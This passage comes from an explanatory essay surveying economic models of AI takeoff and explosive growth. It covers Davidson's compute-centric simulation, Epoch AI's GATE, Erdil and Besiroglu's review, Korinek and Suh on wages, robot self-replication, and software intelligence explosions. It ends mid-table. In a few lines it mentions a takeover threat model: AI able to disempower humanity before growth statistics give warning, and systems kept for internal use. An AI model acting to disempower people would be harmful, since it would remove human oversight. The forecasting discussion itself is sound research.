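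The formula works for research as well as for goods. If AI could suddenly do half the tasks in chip design, the field would advance at least twice as fast at first, then slow down as further advances became harder.

In the 2023 model, effective compute feeds back on itself in two ways. A larger training run produces an AI that can do more kinds of tasks, and more computing power lets firms run more copies of it on each task. Both speed up research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next training run larger. Both also raise output, some of which pays for more chips.

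At first these effects are small compared with the extra money people are putting in. Suppose there are no bottlenecks between tasks and effective compute grows at 100% a year. In this simplified version, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is 100% a year multiplied by the share of tasks it does. Human effort grows by 25% a year, so AI's contribution overtakes it once AI does 25% of tasks. The threshold is about the same for chip research. For spending on chips it is about 45%, because half of the economy's output depends on buildings and machinery, which AI can't replace in the model. With bottlenecks, these thresholds would be somewhat higher.

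Physical equipment sets the final limit. Davidson guesses that if AI did all cognitive work and firms could run unlimited copies but had no new equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and chip research would go about a hundred times faster.

### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimated the length of takeoff by hand, leaving out any help from AI. A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten. Using a larger share of the world's chips covers one factor, and the rest of the investment covers the other three at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

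He then ran the full simulation, still assuming no help from AI. It included complications that the hand calculation had skipped, and takeoff lengthened to about 12 years. Letting AI do research and produce goods shortened takeoff to about five years.

Davidson says automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster overall. It sped up takeoff in every scenario he ran, but the size of the effect varied a good deal. With a low training requirement, takeoff shortened from 16.5 years to 3.7, making it more than four times faster. With his conservative values, it shortened from 46.5 years to 27, making it 1.7 times faster.

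Finally, to account for uncertainty about the inputs, the research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran it 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. They redrew any combination which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Combinations with large gaps often implied this, so redrawing them lowered the typical gap from 10,000 to about 2,000 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowered the median to about three years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the result.

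The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming it finishes by 2100. For example, there is an 80% chance that takeoff is no longer than the 80th-percentile figure.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI research only | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
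| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The figures for AI research are longer because they are measured from an earlier starting point. By the time AI can do 20% of the world's mental work, it may already be doing 40% of the work of improving AI, and the slow early period has passed.

The simulation's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework. In Davidson's comparison, early AI's help with research and output brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in training budgets by about two. The simulation gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2030 and more than a 10% chance that it won't arrive this century.

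The date also depends heavily on Cotra's estimate of the computation required, which Davidson adopted almost unchanged. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The simulation therefore builds on her forecast but can't confirm it.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but, counterintuitively, also makes it end sooner. This is because AI that can do 20% of the work arrives earlier and has more time to help build its successors.

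The simulation also connects takeoff to the question of 2021. These are the median times in which three quantities would double, at various distances from full automation:

| | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 21 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |

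In the simulation, the world economy passes the 2021 report's threshold for explosive growth about two years before AI can do everything. Ten years before AI reaches that point, the economy is growing only slightly faster than usual. But Davidson warns that the output growth rates are too high, because the simulation deploys every AI as soon as it is capable.

Davidson also expected less than a year to pass between AI that matches people at every cognitive task and AI that far surpasses them. He started from the fact that training an AI takes vastly more computation than running it. Suppose training uses 10³² FLOP over four months, and each copy then needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to do one person's work. A tenth of the training chips could run 100 million copies. If doubling the efficiency of the algorithms had by then become a hundred times harder than in 2022, it would take about 4 million researcher-years.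 The copies could supply that in two weeks, though Davidson's own figure is about a month. This calculation assumes that the work divides neatly among 100 million researchers and that none has to wait for a slow experiment.

### What the simulation leaves out

Besides assuming instant use, the simulation leaves out the data and practice environments that AI needs to learn from. Davidson didn't know whether including them would lengthen or shorten takeoff. It would be longer if good data is slow to collect, and the supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years, as chips and algorithms were. He also assumed that people whose tasks disappear move at once to other useful work, and he set the rates of investment himself, whereas a fuller model would derive them from what companies stand to gain.

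These omissions mostly make the simulated takeoff too short, so he lengthened his own estimates by about 30%. He also shifted about ten percentage points of probability towards a takeoff of less than a year, in case progress comes in jumps that a smooth model can't represent. His distribution therefore has the same median as the simulation's but is wider at both ends.

Delays in deployment matter most for growth, since AI raises output only when people use it. In a post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI does what people want. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms who stand to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to let machines make every decision. A transition of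 ten years instead of three would still be extraordinary, but less abrupt than the doubling times suggest.

Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research, where there are fewer regulators and no customers to reassure. AI companies might even use their best systems only internally, to improve the next ones. He gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it had added $3 trillion a year to the economy. In that case, people relying on growth statistics for a warning would get it too late.

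Davidson was less sure how to handle new kinds of work. The simulation has a fixed list of tasks, but new ones keep appearing in the economy, and AI that could do everything people did in 2020 might be unable to do some of them. He treats a new task as a new use of an old one that AI hasn't yet mastered. He didn't find this fully satisfying, and said the objection made him trust the percentage of tasks AI can do less as a measure.

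### How people responded

Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a few months after Davidson released the draft in January 2023. He had previously called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff", but he took that back because progress can be continuous and still be very fast.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. Davidson agreed that this argument makes a sudden jump unlikely but pointed out that the two systems could still arrive a year apart or a second apart.

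The simulation provides a rough test of Christiano's prediction that the world economy would complete a four-year doubling before it began a one-year doubling. This happened in 74% of runs with the higher training requirement and 49% with the lower one. His parallel prediction, that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one, held in 47% and 32% of runs. The model therefore gives moderate support to his view of the final stage of takeoff and less to his view of the earlier stage, when there would be more time to prepare.

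Alexander suspected that forecasts with many inputs end up matching current opinion, because forecasters revisit any input that produces a strange answer. He noticed that 2043 was close to what informed people already believed. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no established opinion for it to match. That rules out Davidson unconsciously copying other people, but it isn't evidence that three years is right.

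He also found two signs that 2043 was too late. The simulation's wake-up came in about 2034, which already looked "way too conservative" to him in 2023. Cotra had also moved her own median to about 2040, partly after reading his work, so a model built to bring her forecast forward now gave a later date than she did. The simulation still used her old estimates, and her newer ones would presumably have moved its date forward too.

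But an earlier wake-up need not make takeoff shorter. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says one sure way to prevent a very sudden takeoff is for developers to do enormous training runs before AI becomes very capable, because they then can't expand just by buying more of the world's chips. So if Alexander was right about wake-up, human-level AI would come sooner, but takeoff might last longer. Davidson didn't recommend early spending as a policy, because it would also leave less time for safety work.

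Alexander looked for inputs that would remove the explosive growth from the model on Epoch AI's website. Most changes only affected when it happened. He could remove it by assuming that extra researchers barely speed up research, or that the tasks left to people hold back everything else, but he thought both assumptions needed values that don't match what economists observe. The website's set of "conservative" inputs also removed it, even after he restored those two to normal, and he couldn't find the cause. The explosive growth therefore survives most changes to a single input but is less robust to changing many together. Davidson's own conservative scenario for takeoff lasts 27 years and his aggressive one five months.

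Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect AI to become dangerous very suddenly, raise the more basic objection that ability may not rise smoothly with computing power. They argue that chimpanzees' and early humans' brains differed fairly little, but only humans built rockets, and that AI might make a similar jump. Someone might also invent a method so much better than current ones that the FLOP calculations would no longer matter.

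Davidson put the chance of a large jump near human level at about 6%. He began with a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had looked at 38 technological trends and found large jumps in 20. He divided that rate by four because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, and by four again because broad abilities should advance more smoothly than narrow ones. That left about 3%, which he doubled in response to the argument about chimpanzees. Each step is reasonable, but the sizes of the adjustments are judgment calls, and dividing by two each time instead of four would have given about 25%. Alexander concluded that the model describes how current methods will develop, and that readers who expect a new method will have little use for it.

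### Which parts came from the 2021 report

Davidson is the clearest link between the two reports, since he wrote both and cites the earlier one at several points. He refers to it for his belief that AI able to do all cognitive work would cause growth of 30% a year or more, and for his choice of automation model. He took that model from Aghion and his co-authors and from Hanson because, he explains, his earlier investigation had covered most mainstream growth models and found nothing more promising. In both reports, he expects growth to speed up once machines can do everything.

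The research equations also match. The φ values that Davidson quoted in 2021 convert to an r of 5 for computer hardware and 6.7 for machine-learning software. In 2023 he used nearly the same figure for hardware, 5.2, but a much more cautious 1.25 for software. The feedback argument, which had been a side argument in an appendix, became central to the new model.

Other parts of the model came from Cotra's forecast, including the idea of measuring AI by training computation, the amount needed for human-level AI, and the method of counting better algorithms as extra FLOP. Davidson also thanks Carl Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Davidson and Karnofsky had both drawn on Shulman's advice in 2021, so some of the argument probably spread through conversation rather than citation.

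Davidson also saw his framework as a quantitative version of an earlier essay, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Yudkowsky had argued that AI able to improve AI would make progress accelerate. He had discussed chip research, algorithms and the returns to greater intelligence, but had not put numbers on the result. Davidson thought the essay gave good reasons to expect acceleration, but no good reason to think takeoff would take weeks rather than years.

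Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec commented on both reports. Ben Garfinkel, whose doubts about the ancient growth record had weakened the historical case, hosted a presentation of the draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Those doubts matter less for the new model, because it estimates returns to research using data from recent decades and doesn't depend on growth having accelerated before 1800.

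The simulation leaves out part of the original feedback. More output still pays for more AI, and more AI still produces more ideas, but those ideas only improve chips and algorithms, not medicines, materials or factories. The model assumes fixed growth rates for the number of workers and for technology in the rest of the economy.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains why Davidson left general research out of the model, citing Karnofsky's PASTA as an example of what he omitted. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, while doubling the inputs to research only doubles the speed at which technology improves, so output takes years to double. He therefore expected AI to raise growth first by producing goods and services, and thought that adding general research would shorten takeoff only a little.

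That simplification is reasonable for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, but it is a serious weakness in forecasting growth afterwards. The simulation leaves out the AI scientists that the 2021 report relied on to automate everything else, and its stock of physical equipment takes many decades after full automation to start doubling every year. Davidson considered this unrealistically slow, since he expected billions of AIs to design robot factories that could build copies of themselves. When Alexander asked why the curves level off at the end, Davidson attributed it to the physical limits on chips and algorithms and to the missing robots. He had left the robots out because the model was "already much too complicated".

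## Which later models apply the feedback to the whole economy?

Davidson's 2023 simulation let AI improve only chips and algorithms, and it left out robots. Later work has applied the feedback to the whole economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for and against explosive growth, and the research group Epoch AI built a simulation in which investors look ahead. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out what full automation would do to wages, and Davidson returned to the question of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu's review draws the most on the 2021 report, while the other three are connected to it mainly through people and shared sources.

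### Three routes to 30% a year

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the industrial revolution did. Both worked at Epoch AI, which had coded Davidson's simulation. Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Davidson commented on it.

They cite the 2021 report and keep its 30% threshold, but require GWP to rise 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

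Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument, which Davidson also makes, is that growth accelerates when r and the combined exponent of the accumulable inputs sum to more than 1. With Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32, that exponent only has to exceed 0.68, and the combined exponent of labour and capital seems to be well above that today. They credit Davidson with noting that this result is hard to escape even when ideas keep getting harder to find.

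They add a reason to trust the theory behind it. If ideas come from people, growth can't run far ahead of population growth, which is limited by how fast people can have children. With the values they use, income per person grows about 1.4 times as fast as the population. The limit on population growth would explain why long-run growth has never stayed far above 3% a year, and it doesn't apply to AI workers.

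Their next argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose technology stands still and the economy invests only in ordinary capital and in AI workers. Growth then passes 30% a year if the cost of adding one AI worker, as productive as an average American, is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. For the cost, they take Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the price of running that many on Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2023. The result is about $15,000 per worker, so the economy would have to save 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

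This depends heavily on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, which Carlsmith also considered plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so the cost would fall back to $15,000 in only about eight years.

The calculation also treats wear as negligible, although the cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. If 30% of the AI workforce and other capital wore out each year, the required saving rate would be 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots, which is a bigger omission because an AI worker without a body can't do the work of an average American.

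Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept the objection that adding workers doesn't make anyone richer. The objection is that if population and output both double, income per person stays the same, and AI workers don't buy consumer goods. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI can't speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology, as long as resources allowed it.

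Their last argument is about a one-off jump in output. If people still do a fraction f of tasks and AI does the rest almost without limit, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same upper limit Davidson used in 2023. With 10% of tasks left to people and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold, which averages more than 30% growth a year if it happens within about 17 years. With 25% of tasks left to people and ρ at −2, output rises only eightfold, which would have to happen in under eight years to exceed that rate.

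They trust this argument least because it only works if AI is enormously productive on the tasks it takes over. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, a small addition to a human workforce of billions.

### Nine objections

The review adds most on what might hold growth back, which the 2021 report covered only briefly. Erdil and Besiroglu rate each objection on a fixed scale, where "unlikely" means a 10–33% chance that the objection prevents explosive growth and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

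| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains tempt governments to allow it, and cheaper training makes rules harder to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Even a very slow transition should take only 30–40 years | Unlikely |
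| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use | People would keep some tasks, which still allows a large jump | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Later revisions of GDP figures show no steady bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than it looks | Cheap AI workers could raise growth without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | If this covers 5–10% of tasks, output could still rise a thousandfold or more | Very unlikely |
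| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy could still grow 1,000 to 10,000 times larger | Very unlikely |

They expect AI regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, where governments cooperate but some countries still build the weapons. Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got the machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament had dropped the policy by the 1840s. But Britain was trying to stop foreigners from copying its machines while letting its own factories use them, so the example doesn't tell us much about a government that wants to slow AI at home.

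To estimate the risk from shortages of land or energy, they start with a variant of the sunrise problem. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. From this they estimate a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower the figure, partly because even a limit at a hundred times today's output would allow 17 years of 30% annual growth.

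The reply on slow automation uses bottlenecks to argue for a late surge in growth. If tasks depend on each other, the last ones automated hold up everything else, so automating 1% of tasks every year would raise output slowly at first and extremely fast near the end. Automation would avoid explosive growth only if the gains were spread evenly over time. For example, a ten-thousandfold increase spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only about 12% a year.

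Several replies use US estimates of how easily capital replaces labour (an elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87) as a stand-in for how easily one task can make up for another. These estimates describe machines and workers in today's economy, but the argument depends on a different quantity, how well an economy could do without its slowest remaining step. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that most of the objections about unautomated tasks would get stronger together if the true elasticity were lower.

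Their conclusion depends heavily on this connection between the objections. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu instead conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI can do nearly all the work in the economy. They think the objections would mostly succeed or fail together, because very capable AI would find ways round many bottlenecks at once. This is reasonable, but they don't calculate how much it should raise the odds, so the final number is a judgement.

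They also put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Both statements can be true only if they think such AI is very likely to arrive. For example, an 80% chance of the AI arriving and a 60% chance of explosive growth if it does would give a 48% chance of both.

Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% probability overall, and about 60% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu's review misreports the 30% as "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems". A reader who relied on the review would think they were more confident than Davidson about AI's effect on growth, when they roughly agreed with him.

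### GATE and the planner who sees the future

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an integrated assessment model. Such models, best known from climate research, join a model of a physical or technical process to a model of the economy. GATE has three linked parts (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu et al., 2025).

The first is computing power. Investment buys chips and pays for research on better chips and algorithms, and together these determine the supply of effective compute. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs improve only chips built later. Expanding the chip supply quickly raises the cost per chip because suppliers can't keep up.

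The second part models how computing power leads to automation. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do by the same amount, from a starting level of compute up to the level needed for full automation. If the whole gap were a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase would automate about another quarter of tasks. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each problem. In the paper's example, a hundred times more computation per problem has the same effect as a training run ten times larger.

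"Digital workers" run on the computing power left over from training. The number working on a task is the computation assigned to that task divided by the amount needed to do one person's work.

The third part models how people, digital workers, buildings and machines, and a fixed supply of land and natural resources produce the world's output. Some of that output goes back into chips and research, which starts the loop again.

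In *GATE*, as in Davidson's 2021 table of three periods, the key step is that AI makes labour accumulable, and the paper uses that term. Golub also picks out this change in *GATE review*, an economist's assessment that Epoch AI commissioned. *GATE* cites Davidson's 2023 report, Erdil and Besiroglu's review and the wider literature on growth, but not the 2021 report, so the idea probably came through the sources it does cite.

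Like the Full Takeoff Model, GATE leaves out AI research on anything except chips and algorithms, and it holds technology in the rest of the economy fixed. According to the GATE paper, adding such research would often make output infinite at a finite date. The model adds up people's well-being over the whole future, which is hard to do when future consumption has no limit. Because GATE omits this research, its growth levels off after full automation instead of continuing to accelerate, and the model probably understates growth in that period.

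GATE differs most from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in how it sets investment. Davidson chose the growth rates of investment himself, including the faster rates after investors "wake up". In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the whole world economy and knows in advance what computing power will make possible. The planner decides how much output people consume, how much goes into chips, research and ordinary capital, and how to divide computing power between training and use. These choices maximize total well-being over time, with less weight on the distant future and on extra consumption by people who are already rich.

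GATE's planner invests heavily in AI before the technology has proved its value. World wages come to roughly $50 trillion a year, so if machines could produce that much, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth up to $25 trillion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that GATE's best investment in AI for 2025 alone is also $25 trillion, and compares this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres.

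The growth results are equally dramatic:

- With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Passing 30% takes an AI that can do about 50–70% of them.
- The default forecast for 2027 is growth of 23%, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It amazed the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about the model.
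- The designers then added three brakes. The planner undervalues research, doesn't know whether AI will ever get past 30% of tasks, and can't move workers out of jobs that machines have taken. With all three on, growth is about 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, say the results led them to think that bottlenecks between tasks hold back growth less than they had expected, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The finding about bottlenecks doesn't come from assuming that tasks easily replace one another, since the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6.

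The second finding is harder to accept, because investment in 2025 is one of the few things in the model that anyone could check at once, and GATE's figure was about fifty times too high. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed that figure. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, such as fear of regulation or taxes, but say they can't tell which is right. They take the gap as some evidence that investors are too cautious. They also allow that the model may be missing something investors can see, and the gap is at least as good evidence for that.

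Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, warns against treating the model's numbers as precise predictions. The model assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, including physical ones. It leaves out the supply of training data, competition between companies, prices, wages and interest rates. Its workers either change jobs instantly or never find another. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists matching the model to real-world data as further work.

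GATE is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, which other people can change. Its results are very far from mainstream ones. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists GATE at 30% alongside figures below 1% from economists at the OECD and the European Central Bank.

### What happens to wages

The 2021 report was about total output. It had much less to say about who would receive it, and GATE can't answer the question because it has no wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model both. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do.)

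In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a certain level. That level rises exponentially as AI improves. The outcome depends on whether task complexity has an upper limit.

Suppose some harder work always remains for people, however far AI advances. If each doubling of the difficulty that machines can handle removes half of the remaining tasks, the share left to people falls to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, but never reaches zero. This is the "business-as-usual" scenario, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate. Wages can keep rising because people move to the remaining tasks and have more and more capital to work with. But wages can fall if automation moves faster than the economy can build up capital.

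If there is a most complex task, full automation arrives on the date machines can perform it. Korinek and Suh took their dates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their "baseline AGI" scenario reaches full automation within 20 years and the "aggressive" one within 5.

In both, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Korinek and Suh prove that this happens however much people save. Once a machine can do anything a worker can, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs. Meanwhile output grows rapidly, and with enough automation the model can produce a growth singularity. Automation makes labour accumulable, which makes explosive growth possible, but it also drives down wages.

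They also find that slowing automation could give workers significant gains but cause a growing loss of output. A government might therefore want to choose the speed of automation, which Davidson had treated as something to forecast.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) says the scenarios depend on how complex human work is and how fast AI improves. Nobody has measured how complex human work is. People have always found new work when machines took over the old, which is what we would see if there were no limit to how complex tasks can get, but also if there were a limit that machines hadn't yet come near. The model is therefore more useful for seeing what each assumption implies than for choosing between them.

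The clearest link with the 2021 report is Korinek, who reviewed its drafts in depth. But he had already written a survey of growth models with advanced AI with Philip Trammell in 2020, and Erdil and Besiroglu credit that survey with making the point earlier that such models tend to produce explosive growth.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson's simulation left out robots. In 2025 he and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, described what they call the industrial explosion, in which the feedback loop moves into the physical world and robots and factories build more robots and factories.

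They expect it to start after AI has taken over mental work, and to go more slowly. The computation chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles in a year or less. Robots probably improve more slowly, and building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

In the first of the explosion's three stages, AI would direct human workers, guiding each one as well as the best manager and the best colleague could. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double each worker's output, that better-run firms would triple it, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. They multiply these gains and round the result to a tenfold increase in physical output.

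Robots would then replace the human workers, and factories could build copies of themselves without people. In the last stage, machines would become tiny, because smaller machines are quicker to build.

For the second stage they estimate how long the number of robots would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it. They use two methods:

- American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year. If all that output were new factories, the stock would double in two years. Skilled AI management might cut this by a factor of two to four, but other adjustments lengthen it, and they settle on about a year.
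- If a humanoid robot could earn a productive manual worker's wage, it would pay for its own construction in about five months. Allowing for complications raises this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it again to about a year.

Overall, they are a little more cautious and expect an initial doubling time of between one and a few years. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Doubling every year is 100% annual growth, far above the 2021 threshold, but it would take a while to show up in GWP because robots would start as a tiny part of the economy.

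The doublings would also get faster as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, production has to double between one and ten times for costs to halve, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots. Their middle case is three doublings, which is Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy. The r of about a third in the 2021 argument comes from the same estimate, which Davidson and Hadshar apply to machines that make machines.

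If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the total never exceeds six years. Starting from about 100,000 humanoid robots, there would be 26 billion just before the six years were up, and the latest doublings would have taken less than two weeks each. The limit is two years if costs halve with every doubling instead of every third, and ten years if they halve with every fifth.

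The process would stop before then, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast it could go. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks. They think energy would limit the total number of robots. If each robot used as much power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion of them.

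The estimate of a year is much better supported than the later acceleration. It is based on what factories produce now, though it ignores the mines, power stations and ports that would also have to double. The acceleration depends on costs continuing to fall at the same rate through eighteen or more doublings. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a single type of equipment could hold up everything else, and that they haven't allowed for this.

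### How other papers use Davidson's numbers

Papers that don't model growth in this detail also cite Davidson's work. Two recent examples show how a claim can change when another author repeats it.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) They find that even a small risk justifies large spending on AI safety. Growiec had reviewed drafts of the 2021 report. The paper cites both that report and Trammell and Korinek's survey for the claim that AI could greatly speed up growth.

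Growiec and Prettner expect economic growth to rise towards 20–30% a year because the world's general computing power has historically grown that fast. This happens to match the range Cotra used to define transformative AI, though they base it on the history of chips. Their reasoning is also more cautious than Davidson's. In their model, economic growth catches up with growth in the supply of computers and robots, and they set aside the possibility that AI scientists would make that supply grow faster still.

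*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One of its starting assumptions is that AI able to do research could enter a loop in which more and better AI does more research. The paper calls this plausible "based on research on economic growth models". If so, people might have very little time to notice and fix a problem, and AI may have to do some of the safety work itself.

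When they review forecasts of when such AI will arrive, they quote two of Davidson's numbers. One is the 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, which comes from his March 2021 report on the sunrise method, published three months before the growth report. The other is 2043, the median date in his 2023 simulation. They describe it as a date for transformative AI, but in the simulation it was the date by which AI could do all mental work, which Davidson had treated as a harder target.

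## What happens when the feedback is confined to AI research?

The feedback loop in Davidson's 2021 report passes through the whole economy, because output has to be reinvested in the machines and robots that produce more output. A shorter loop could run inside a single AI company, without the company buying more chips. AI systems write better software for AI, which lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again.

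The idea predates the 2021 report. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Ray Solomonoff put one into equations in 1985, imagining AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster machines finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years.

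Recent researchers usually leave new chips out of the feedback loop, because factories take years to build and software takes almost no time to copy. They call an acceleration that comes from better software alone a software intelligence explosion. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves into superintelligence within a few years, may depend on such an explosion.

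### Why the returns have to exceed 1

Whether the loop speeds up depends mainly on r, defined here as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because they run twice as many AI researchers or because each one does better work.

If AI does all the research, each doubling of software doubles the workforce but also makes the next doubling harder to find. If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last one (2 to the power 1/1.2), so the doubled workforce finishes it in 89% of the time. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much research and 19% longer. The table shows the number of days each doubling takes if the first takes 30.

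| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 27 | 30 | 36 |
| 3rd | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| 4th | 21 | 30 | 50 |
| 5th | 19 | 30 | 60 |
| 10th | 11 | 30 | 143 |
| Total for ten | 188 | 300 | 738 |

With an r of 1.2, all future doublings together take about nine months, so the formula gives infinite progress within that time. With an r of 0.8, the loop doesn't sustain itself and progress slows, but the formula still gives about a 120-fold improvement in software in the first year.

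This condition is harder to meet than the 2021 one, in which machines and robots contributed about 0.9 of the total that had to exceed 1. With chips fixed, r alone has to exceed 1, and for the economy as a whole it is only about a third. The case for a software explosion is that progress is unusually easy in AI software.

### How high are the returns?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields. They put most weight on image recognition, where Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need in order to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

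Those figures come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast, and some of the progress may have come from experimenting on more chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration at about 50%, which is consistent with a range centred almost exactly on the threshold.

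Later estimates of r appear in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI compared their results with a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
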